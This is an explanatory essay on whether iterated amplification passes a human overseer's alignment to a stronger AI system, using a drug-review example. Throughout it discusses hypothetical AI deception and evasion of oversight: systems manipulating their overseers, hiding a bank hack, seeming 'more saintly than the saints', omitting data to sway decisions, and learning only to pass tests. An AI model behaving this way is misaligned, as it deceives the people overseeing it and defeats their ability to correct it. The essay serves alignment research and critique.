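Christiano's main reply to Yudkowsky doesn't require the components to understand the conclusion. He says he never argued that a system is aligned because its parts are. He thinks misalignment results from "specific optimization pressures" that a developer can try to avoid. His plan is to build weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combine them in a way that adds capability but no such optimization, and repeat.

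In the drug review, such a pressure would arise if the system wrote 1,000 draft recommendations, asked copies of the reviewer to rate them, and submitted the one rated highest. This procedure searches for text that reviewers like, so a misleading draft may win even though none of the copies wants to deceive anyone. The same copies would run no such search if one added up the counts and another wrote a recommendation from the totals. Yudkowsky describes a larger version, in which a system has so many agents that it runs an evolutionary search for whatever earns their approval. He expects that it would end up manipulating them. Christiano agrees that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization, and says that amplification works only if it can add capability without such optimization.

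A participant in the LessWrong discussion accused him of claiming to have removed the pressure towards misalignment. He replied that removing it was his goal, and named several pressures he was still struggling with. People in the system may optimize hard to keep up with competitors, in ways they can't align. Ideas may spread among the components because those ideas are good at spreading. A component may occasionally start to pursue harmful aims of its own.

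Part of Christiano's remedy concerns how components phrase their questions, which he discusses in the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment. "Corrigible" here means roughly that an AI tries to help the user and keeps the user in control. Christiano says a component should never just ask for the fastest way to make the user some toast. It should ask for a method together with its pros and cons, so that the search for speed doesn't outpace the search for side effects. A component should likewise make clear when its question relies on a guess about the user's values. A copy in the drug review could ask which recommendation is best if the reviewer's limit is five extra injuries per 10,000 patients. It would be safer to ask what to do given that five is the system's best guess at her limit, because one possible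 answer is to check with her.

None of this depends on what any component thinks of the final answer. A copy could phrase every question carefully and still not understand the system's conclusion. Christiano's reply therefore changes the inheritance claim. The components' alignment now matters because they have to carry out the process properly, and the system is aligned if no step introduces harmful optimization. This claim is easier to defend because it doesn't require any component to understand general relativity or agree with what the system says about it.

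One participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that if components need not understand the conclusion, their own alignment hardly matters as long as they do their jobs faithfully. Alignment would then depend entirely on how the system combines their work, and getting that right seemed to the participant just as hard as aligning an AI in the ordinary way. Yudkowsky later argued that anyone who could check small steps for properties that add up to an intelligent and aligned system would already know how to build one directly. Christiano agreed that such a person would have solved alignment, but pointed out that the resulting system might be very inefficient, since someone might be able to tell which ways of thinking are safe without knowing which are effective.

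Trouble may also have causes other than optimization pressure. The teams in the sepsis task seem to have done worse mainly through neglect, not by searching for something harmful. Christiano would probably call this a failure of competence. He said the same of Dai's example, in which an AI asked to make money hacks into a bank because it doesn't know its user would object. He thinks a competent AI would avoid such a mistake, and that people could recover from it. He would call the AI incorrigible if it hid the hack because it expected the user to stop it. But a system could pass this test and still do something that every one of its components would have forbidden.

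### Well behaved because it is weak

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, questions whether there is any alignment for amplification to preserve. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), he argues that alignment nearly always depends on an agent's circumstances and power. A spam filter is aligned with people as long as it can't influence which messages anyone sends or receives. An agent may be well behaved only because it lacks power, or because it hasn't thought of certain policies.

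He makes the point precisely by considering a series of systems, each stronger than the last. Let Aₙ be the nth system, Tₙ the tasks it works on and Pₙ the policies it can choose from. Armstrong accepts that developers could probably ensure the following:

If Aₙ is aligned on Tₙ using Pₙ, then Aₙ₊₁ is also aligned on Tₙ using Pₙ.

But people build stronger systems to do new tasks in new ways, so what matters is whether Aₙ₊₁ is aligned on Tₙ₊₁ using Pₙ₊₁, which is a different and harder question. Armstrong imagines a goal that matches human happiness in all ordinary circumstances. Each system passes this goal on unchanged to a more powerful successor, until one is powerful enough to create extraordinary circumstances, in which pursuing the goal is disastrous.

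Even a well-meaning person can change in this way. Armstrong pictures himself as the human at one level of such a series, trusting his own judgment but not that of the people who will direct the stronger systems. He might decide to use his AI assistants to manipulate those people for the greater good. On a smaller scale, a copy of the drug reviewer might think the final copy won't take liver injuries seriously enough. Her values could be the same as before, and she might still leave the doubtful diagnoses out of her summary to influence the final copy.

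Christiano replies that one can describe an agent's motives without reference to its power. He says he doesn't know what Armstrong really wants, even in everyday matters, but could still do his best to help him get it, and could do the same for an alien. Armstrong thinks the main difficulty is establishing what people really want in strange circumstances, especially since they are easy to manipulate. Christiano later confirms that by "aligned" he also means that a system would judge its successors in a way that preserves alignment. Armstrong accepts that alignment in this sense passes from each system to the next, but he finds the concept much less intuitive and doubts that it would achieve much.

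Christiano's answer deals with the logical objection, because trying to help is a motive that an agent can have at any level of power. But it doesn't give developers a way to identify which weak systems have that motive. An agent that wants to help may behave exactly like one that merely has no harmful options, until somebody gives them more options.

### Knowing what a conclusion will do

Yudkowsky says that alignment applies to what an agent understands. An agent might understand the subject matter behind a conclusion, or it might understand how acting on the conclusion will affect the things it cares about. The person in Searle's room seems to need only the second kind of understanding. If somebody slipped them a note in English saying "your next reply orders the fish", they could refuse to send the reply without learning any Chinese.

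Similarly, the drug reviewer doesn't need to know how the drug damages the liver to care about eight extra injuries per 10,000 patients. The agents in Yudkowsky's example could understand that a neural network will decide which patients get treatment, and could compare how many patients it misses under the old and new training methods, without knowing any calculus. So a component can apply its values to a conclusion whose subject it doesn't understand, if somebody can describe the conclusion's effects in terms it knows and it has some way to check the description.

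In an amplified system, a component that relies on a summary would depend on the other components that write it. Armstrong points out that whoever summarizes information and predicts outcomes for the human can push her towards almost any decision. They don't need to lie or conspire, because true statements can easily mislead people and a bias shared by all the summarizers would be enough.

Small tasks make it harder for the components to write good notes. Dai compares being helpful to translating. A fluent translator can't state most of what she knows, and can use it only when she sees a whole sentence. If people's sense of what a user wants works the same way, a component who sees only a fragment of a request will take it too literally, without noticing that it is ambiguous. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that has to drive a virtuous person to an important meeting. Whether it may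 run over a pigeon on the way depends on whether the pigeon is one of a city's many or the last male passenger pigeon. The agent needs either the whole context or instructions that cover every such trade-off. Giving every component the whole context would defeat the purpose of splitting the task, and Armstrong thinks writing complete instructions would be as hard as the original problem.

Harms that nobody thought to ask about are worse still. Yudkowsky's example is a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Anyone can run it and see that it works, but it is much harder to establish that it isn't also doing something else, such as using the computer's memory to send cellphone signals. Christiano hopes to handle this with a smarter overseer that can examine the thinking of the system that wrote the program, and with methods for finding the situations in which a system would behave worst. He told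 Yudkowsky that if either proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

Christiano argues that looking for harm may be easier than understanding the subject matter. Suppose the system adopts a theory that secretly pursues its own aims. To succeed, the theory has to contain thoughts about how to get around its human overseers. Other components could look for those thoughts, and he expects this search to be easier than the one that found the theory. The argument depends on the components being able to divide up this search too. It also covers only deliberate harm, since a theory with an accidental harmful side effect contains no such thoughts.

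Christiano later made understanding a condition of the whole approach. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he writes that the alignment of repeated amplification largely depends on whether HCH knows whatever any simpler program knows. He also asks whether some kinds of reasoning work but are fundamentally beyond human understanding. This accepts part of Yudkowsky's objection, because the system can't be safe if it relies on reasoning that the system as a whole doesn't understand. But Christiano allows for the tree to understand reasoning that no person in it understands.

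Suppose the system designs a modified migraine drug using chemistry that no copy of the reviewer could learn in a day. If 3,000 patients take it in a trial and none suffers a serious liver injury, she can be 95% confident, without understanding the chemistry, that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1.2 in 1,000 for the old drug. But if the new drug damages hearing after five years, the trial won't reveal it, and she may not think to test for it unless somebody who understands the chemistry tells her to.

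## Which kind of endorsement each inheritance claim needs

The system that designed the modified drug may have meant well and followed an honest procedure, and patients could still lose their hearing. The claim that it "inherited" the reviewer's alignment could mean at least four things, and each needs a different kind of endorsement from the components.

### Four claims under one name

The *motive claim* is that the system pursues no goal its components would reject. It is the closest of the four claims to Christiano's definition of alignment, which concerns what a system is trying to do.

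The *quality claim* is that the system's answers are at least as good as the components' own, judged by the components' standards. The *succession claim* applies to systems built in levels, where each system helps to produce and check a more capable one. The claim is that each level approves only suitable successors, which then do the same. The *process claim* is that combining the components introduces no harmful optimization. Christiano said in his reply to Yudkowsky that this was his aim.

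The motive and process claims might both be true of the system that designed the modified drug, while the quality claim is false because the reviewer would never have traded patients' hearing for fewer liver injuries. Conversely, a system might give excellent answers for years to win trust that it needs for an end she would reject. Christiano accepts that good motives don't guarantee good results. In a comment on *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), an explainer that he partly reviewed, he writes that iterated amplification isn't really intended to avoid catastrophic mistakes, "just to avoid intentional catastrophic actions". A regulator would therefore misunderstand him by concluding that a system's recommendations are sound because it is aligned in his sense.

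### How the four readings do

Ideally, a reading of "endorse" would pass four tests. It would let the system exceed the component, since otherwise the system would be unnecessary. It would let a system fail to earn endorsement, since otherwise the inheritance claim would be true by definition. Endorsement would track whether the conclusion is right. It would also chain, so that if level 0 endorses level 1 and level 1 endorses level 2, then level 0 endorses level 2.

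| Reading | Lets the system exceed the component | Can fail | Tracks whether the conclusion is right | Chains over many levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance agreement | No | Yes | Only as well as the component does alone | Yes, if the agreement is exact |
| Informed endorsement | Yes, as far as the component can follow | Yes | Only if she would refuse a false conclusion argued equally well | No |
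| Idealized endorsement | Yes | Only if the ideal doesn't refer to the system | Yes for facts, if the ideal includes them; for values, it depends on the ideal | Only if every level answers to the same ideal |
| Deference | Yes | Yes before the system runs, but hardly afterwards | Only if she has good evidence that the system is reliable | Only if the trust covers the choice of successors |

Advance agreement holds across any number of levels because the answers never change, which also leaves no room for improvement. If every level gives the same answers as the level below, level 1,000 gives the reviewer's own answers. Approximate agreement allows some improvement, but it doesn't guarantee agreement across many levels. If each level differs from the last on 1% of questions, level 100 could in principle differ from the reviewer on all of them.

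Informed endorsement is not automatic, because the reviewer can read the argument and refuse to endorse it. How reliably her endorsement indicates that the conclusion is true depends on her checks. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model's answers can influence which question a person asks next, so the limit on false claims passing a check has to hold whatever course the conversation has taken. A reviewer who checks only what the system's summary highlights has no guarantee that this limit holds.

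Idealized endorsement depends heavily on how the ideal is defined. If the ideal is whatever the system concludes, the system earns the endorsement automatically. A reviewer who knew every relevant fact would, by definition, be right about the injury rate. But two such reviewers could still set different limits on liver injuries, so there may be no definite answer about the limit for the system to track.

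A reviewer who endorses by deference has her chance to object before the system runs. Once she has approved the plan, she will reject a conclusion only if it is absurd enough to make her suspect a fault, so her endorsement adds no evidence beyond what made her trust the plan.

None of the four kinds of endorsement passes every test, but not every inheritance claim needs one that does. Chaining, the test on which informed endorsement does worst, matters most for systems with many levels.

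### Why understanding doesn't pass up the chain

Suppose the reviewer can follow a 40-page argument in a day. Level 1 consists of 100 copies of her and can follow 4,000 pages in that time. Level 2 consists of 100 copies of level 1, and it writes a 4,000-page case for withdrawing a drug. Level 1 follows and accepts this case, and the reviewer follows and accepts level 1's own 40-page arguments. She still can't follow level 2's case, so informed endorsement isn't transitive.

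Level 1 could write her 40 pages about level 2's case. If level 1 has found a shorter argument, she can follow it and endorse the conclusion herself. More often, the 40 pages will contain sentences such as "we checked all 300 drug interactions and found no errors". Accepting these means trusting level 1, so after only two levels her informed endorsement has become deference.

Christiano seems to take this for granted. In his comments on the explainer, the overseer is a human working with a team of AI systems, because an unaided person would not understand the AI's actions at all. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, the assistants do most of the inspecting, and the operator relies on their judgment because she trusts that they are aligned.

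Deference can chain, and Elga's formula for deferring to an expert shows when. Write P₀ for the reviewer's probabilities, P₁ for level 1's and P₂ for level 2's. Suppose that each defers to the next:

P₀(X | level 1 has P₁) = P₁(X)

P₁(H | level 2 has P₂) = P₂(H)

Let H be the claim that the drug is dangerous. Suppose the first equation holds for every claim X, including claims about level 2. Once the reviewer learns both levels' opinions, her probability for H is P₁(H | level 2 has P₂), which equals P₂(H) by the second equation. She ends up with level 2's opinion without having assessed level 2. But if she trusts level 1 only about injury counts, the first equation doesn't cover claims about how level 2's opinions relate to the truth, and the derivation fails. She needs to trust level 1's judgment of other systems, and a system that counts injuries well may judge other systems badly.

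Idealized endorsement needs no chain if every level is judged against an idealized version of the original reviewer, because whether level 100 matches that standard doesn't depend on the levels in between. If each level is instead judged by an idealized version of the level below, small differences can add up, as they do with approximate agreement.

### An alignment that includes judging the next level

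According to Armstrong, a system that is "aligned" in Christiano's sense must take no unaligned actions and must judge more capable systems in a way that preserves alignment. Because alignment includes this ability to judge, each more capable system must also be fit to judge the one above it.

With this definition, the induction works. If A₀ is aligned, it approves A₁ only if A₁ is aligned, and A₁ then does the same for A₂. But A₀ counts as aligned only if neither it nor any system in the line of approvals it starts takes an unaligned action. Calling A₀ aligned therefore already assumes that A₁₀₀₀ behaves well, so the induction by itself gives no new reason to expect that. Armstrong objects that the scheme relies on humans being able to ensure this at the start. The scheme would help only if developers could recognize, in a system weak enough to test, some trait that leads to good approvals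 at every later level.

Armstrong expects that any candidate for this trait will turn out in one of four ways, and the drug review can illustrate each:

- The trait doesn't pass from level to level. "Recommends what the reviewer would recommend" is like this, because it gives no guidance once the levels take on questions she can't answer.
- The trait already contains everything people want, so the induction works but does nothing. Anyone who had a complete rulebook for weighing the harms and benefits of every possible drug could give it straight to the final system.
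- The trait passes from level to level but is too narrow. Each level might make sure that the next never falsifies an injury count, while level 1,000 has terrible views about when to withdraw a drug.
- The trait passes on and the result is good, but only one or two levels are really needed. Developers might know what they want apart from a few specific problems, and build a few tightly constrained levels to solve those.

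He thinks the first three are more likely than the last. A commenter replied with a case that his list seems to leave out. A system might want to help people but know that it isn't sure how best to do so, and so keep asking them for feedback and deferring to them. It could pass through many levels before it learned what people ultimately want, and the induction would have mattered at each level.

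The FAQ relies on the same trait. It concedes that in a chain of 100 well-meaning assistants, each delegating to the next, the last would probably have an extremely distorted idea of what the operator cares about. Developers should therefore try to pass on alignment plus "extreme caution" about whether one is aligned and cautious enough. Christiano calls this corrigibility. A corrigible system that is unsure asks its overseer, and the overseer's assistants either answer confidently or ask the human.

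In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) gives a reason to think that corrigibility would repair itself. An agent with a slightly wrong idea of its overseer's preferences can still know that the overseer would want that idea to improve, so it will try to build successors that share the overseer's real preferences rather than its own mistaken version of them. Christiano compares such systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, who are much safer than people walking on a balance beam. Drift large enough to destroy the corrigibility itself could still prevent this repair, and he calls the argument "not at all formal".

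*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a formal method for turning nearly any goal into one that allows changes requested through designated channels, without sacrificing performance. It also describes a version that extends this property to any new agents a corrigible agent creates. The experiments used small grid worlds, so they are a long way from systems that design their own successors. Even if the method scales, accepting corrections is a narrow trait in Armstrong's sense, because somebody still has to know which corrections to request. Redwood Research likewise says that its "basin of good deference" requires more than corrigibility. The author is "pretty confident" that something like this basin exists, but finds it unclear how it works or how easily a system could end up in it.

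### Small failures over many levels

Another commenter on Armstrong's account asked what happens if each step is slightly unreliable. If alignment has a 99.9% chance of surviving each level, its chance of surviving 100 levels is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 levels is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. This assumes that failures are independent and equally likely at every level, and that no later level repairs them.

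Assuming that levels fail independently is pessimistic for the chain itself. If a single shared cause made either every level fail or none, the chain would survive 99.9% of the time, whatever its length. But the usual remedy is to have three copies at each level vote, and there the assumption of independence is optimistic. If the copies fail independently, at least two of the three fail together only about three times in a million, and a chain of 1,000 levels survives 99.7% of the time.

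The explainer uses the example of Kim to show how copies can fail together. Kim almost never steals for fun, and requiring most of Kim's copies to approve each theft makes this even rarer. But Kim will always steal if Kim's crush says to, and so will every copy. If a tenth of all failures have a shared cause like this, voting can't remove them, and the chance of surviving 1,000 levels falls back to about 90%.

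Failures probably aren't equally likely at every level either. The commenter pointed out that a system can judge its successor better if the successor is only slightly more capable, but smaller steps mean more of them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) models this trade-off. Each level is a contest between an overseer and a more capable system that is trying to defeat it, and both have Elo ratings, as chess players do. Oversight works only if the overseer wins every contest, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of winning each one.

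Suppose an overseer beats an equally capable system 99% of the time, and developers want to reach a system 1,200 points more capable than their first overseer. If general ability helps both sides equally, their formula gives these results:

| Number of levels | Chance that every level succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 7 | 83% |
| 20 | 75% |
| 100 | 34% |

Adding levels helps at first, then hurts, because even a tiny step carries a 1% risk. Engels and colleagues also warn that real steps may depend on each other in ways that reduce or worsen errors.

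Corrigibility is meant to overturn the assumption that nobody repairs a failure. Suppose each sound level has a 0.1% chance of producing an unsound one, and each unsound level has a probability r of producing a sound one. In the long run, a share r / (r + 0.001) of levels will be sound. That share is 99.8% if r is one half, 91% if r is only 1%, and zero if r is zero. The length of the chain then matters much less than whether faulty levels get repaired.

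Some faults look like perfect inheritance, so no level would try to repair them. A third commenter imagined an AI whose energy use isn't aligned. It starts at one watt and uses ten times as much after each round of improvement. After ten rounds it uses ten gigawatts, which is clearly a problem, and after 19 it would use ten billion gigawatts, which would be a catastrophe. Yet each level might resemble the one before in every respect that anyone had tested.

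### The motive claim needs endorsement of ends

The claim that the system pursues no end its components would reject requires a component to endorse the system's ends, but not its conclusions. The weakest kind of endorsement that supports this claim is informed endorsement of a description of what the system is trying to achieve. Advance agreement is enough for familiar ends. For example, Christiano says he can tell now that he wouldn't want an AI to try to change his values without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation. But a capable system may adopt intermediate goals that nobody thought to ask about, and the component would have to hear about those before she could accept or reject them.

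In the drug review, the reviewer would learn that the system is trying to estimate the rate of liver injury and apply her own limit to it. She can approve of that without following the analysis, even while she still believes the drug is safe.

The best objection is that she can only judge the ends that somebody reports to her. The FAQ proposes random, very thorough audits of a system's justifications, with severe punishment for subversive ones, much as tax authorities deter fraud, but it says this doesn't guarantee honest answers. If the system were much more capable than the reviewer, other AI systems would have to do the auditing, and her endorsement would then rest on deference to them.

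Even with honest reports, the motive claim guarantees less than it may seem to. The FAQ acknowledges that an assistant could accidentally persuade its operator to become a suicide bomber while thinking only in ways the operator approves of. It replies that a very capable human assistant might do the same, and that Christiano isn't trying to prevent such outcomes. This reply is a fair defense of the motive claim, but it doesn't support the quality claim.

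The motive claim also doesn't depend on amplification. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) separates two foundations of Christiano's program: the idea of AI systems that do only what their supervisors would want, and iterated amplification as a way to build them. A developer could accept the idea while rejecting amplification as the method.

### The quality claim needs an independent ideal

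The reviewer's present opinion isn't enough to show that the system's answers are at least as good by the components' standards, because she may reject a good answer or accept a persuasive bad one. Where she can check the work, as with the injury rate, informed endorsement is enough, provided that tests with planted errors show she refuses false conclusions. The recommendation itself also depends on her values, so there the claim needs idealized endorsement, with an ideal defined without reference to the system. One suitable ideal is what the reviewer would conclude after spending five months on the reports and the patients.

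Christiano's own work on the limits of amplification raises a difficulty for this match. He imagines that his brain contains a random function. The only way to learn its value for a sequence of ones and zeros is to feed him the sequence, one digit per second, and have him report the value. If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, it cannot discover his answers for sequences longer than N digits. What a person would value after long reflection may be similar. If five months with patients would change the reviewer's limit in ways that no one-day copy could predict, adding more copies won't reveal the new limit.

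Christiano doesn't think this matters much, because an AI with a minimal understanding of human values could still keep people in control and learn the rest later by interacting with them. That may be enough for the motive claim. But the regulator has to decide now whether eight extra injuries per 10,000 patients are too many, so she needs to know the limit itself.

### The succession claim needs deference

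If there are more than a few levels and each must approve the next, deference is the weakest kind of endorsement that works. Requiring advance agreement would prevent any progress, informed endorsement fails after a level or two, and nobody can consult an ideal reviewer about level 50 except through the levels below it. The deference has to include trust in how each level chooses its successor. If the regulator lets this year's drug-review system approve next year's, she needs more than its good record on drugs. She also needs evidence about how it evaluates other systems, such as whether it rejects candidates that she has secretly trained to undercount injuries.

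*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* makes the strongest case against relying on such evidence. It compares developers to shipbuilders who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake. They can fix every leak they find there, but the ship may still break up in an ocean storm after ten years of wear. To prevent that, they need a theory of how oceans differ from lakes. AI developers have little theory of how a system will change once it has run large research projects and redesigned parts of itself. If they train away each fault they notice, they may only teach the system to pass their tests. A corrigible AI would want to help, but it too would be guessing about situations it had never been in.

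The post concludes that this path is "near guaranteed to fail". Its evidence for that confidence is thin, since it relies on imagining hidden faults and estimating by intuition how likely they are. But it makes a convincing narrower point, which in the calculation above means that r is close to zero for exactly the faults that survive testing. A regulator who planted undercounting systems would learn how well the current system catches undercounting, but not whether it would detect a successor that behaves differently only when it has more power.

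### The process claim needs endorsement of the method

If inheritance means only that no harmful optimization arises when the components work together, no component has to endorse the conclusion in any of the four senses. At most, somebody has to give informed endorsement to the method. This is easy in the drug review because the whole plan fits on a page, and the reviewer can see before the work starts that no step searches for whatever text would please her.

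In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Armstrong objects that approval can itself create the harmful optimization. Suppose a person runs several copies of a system on the same question and stops as soon as she sees a plan she likes. Distillation then trains the next system to produce acceptable plans as quickly as possible. Armstrong thinks that after a few more levels the systems would be extremely good at manipulating her. Checking for corrupted systems doesn't solve the problem, because it rewards systems for appearing uncorrupted, and it may be easier for a corrupt one to seem "more saintly than the saints". He argues that even the criteria for preserving alignment would have this effect unless perfect.

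So the regulator must be careful how she uses the reviewer's endorsement. If she shows the reviewer one finished recommendation and investigates a refusal, she puts little pressure on the system to please the reviewer. If she sends back draft after draft until the reviewer signs, or trains next year's system on the signed drafts, she is selecting for drafts the reviewer will sign.
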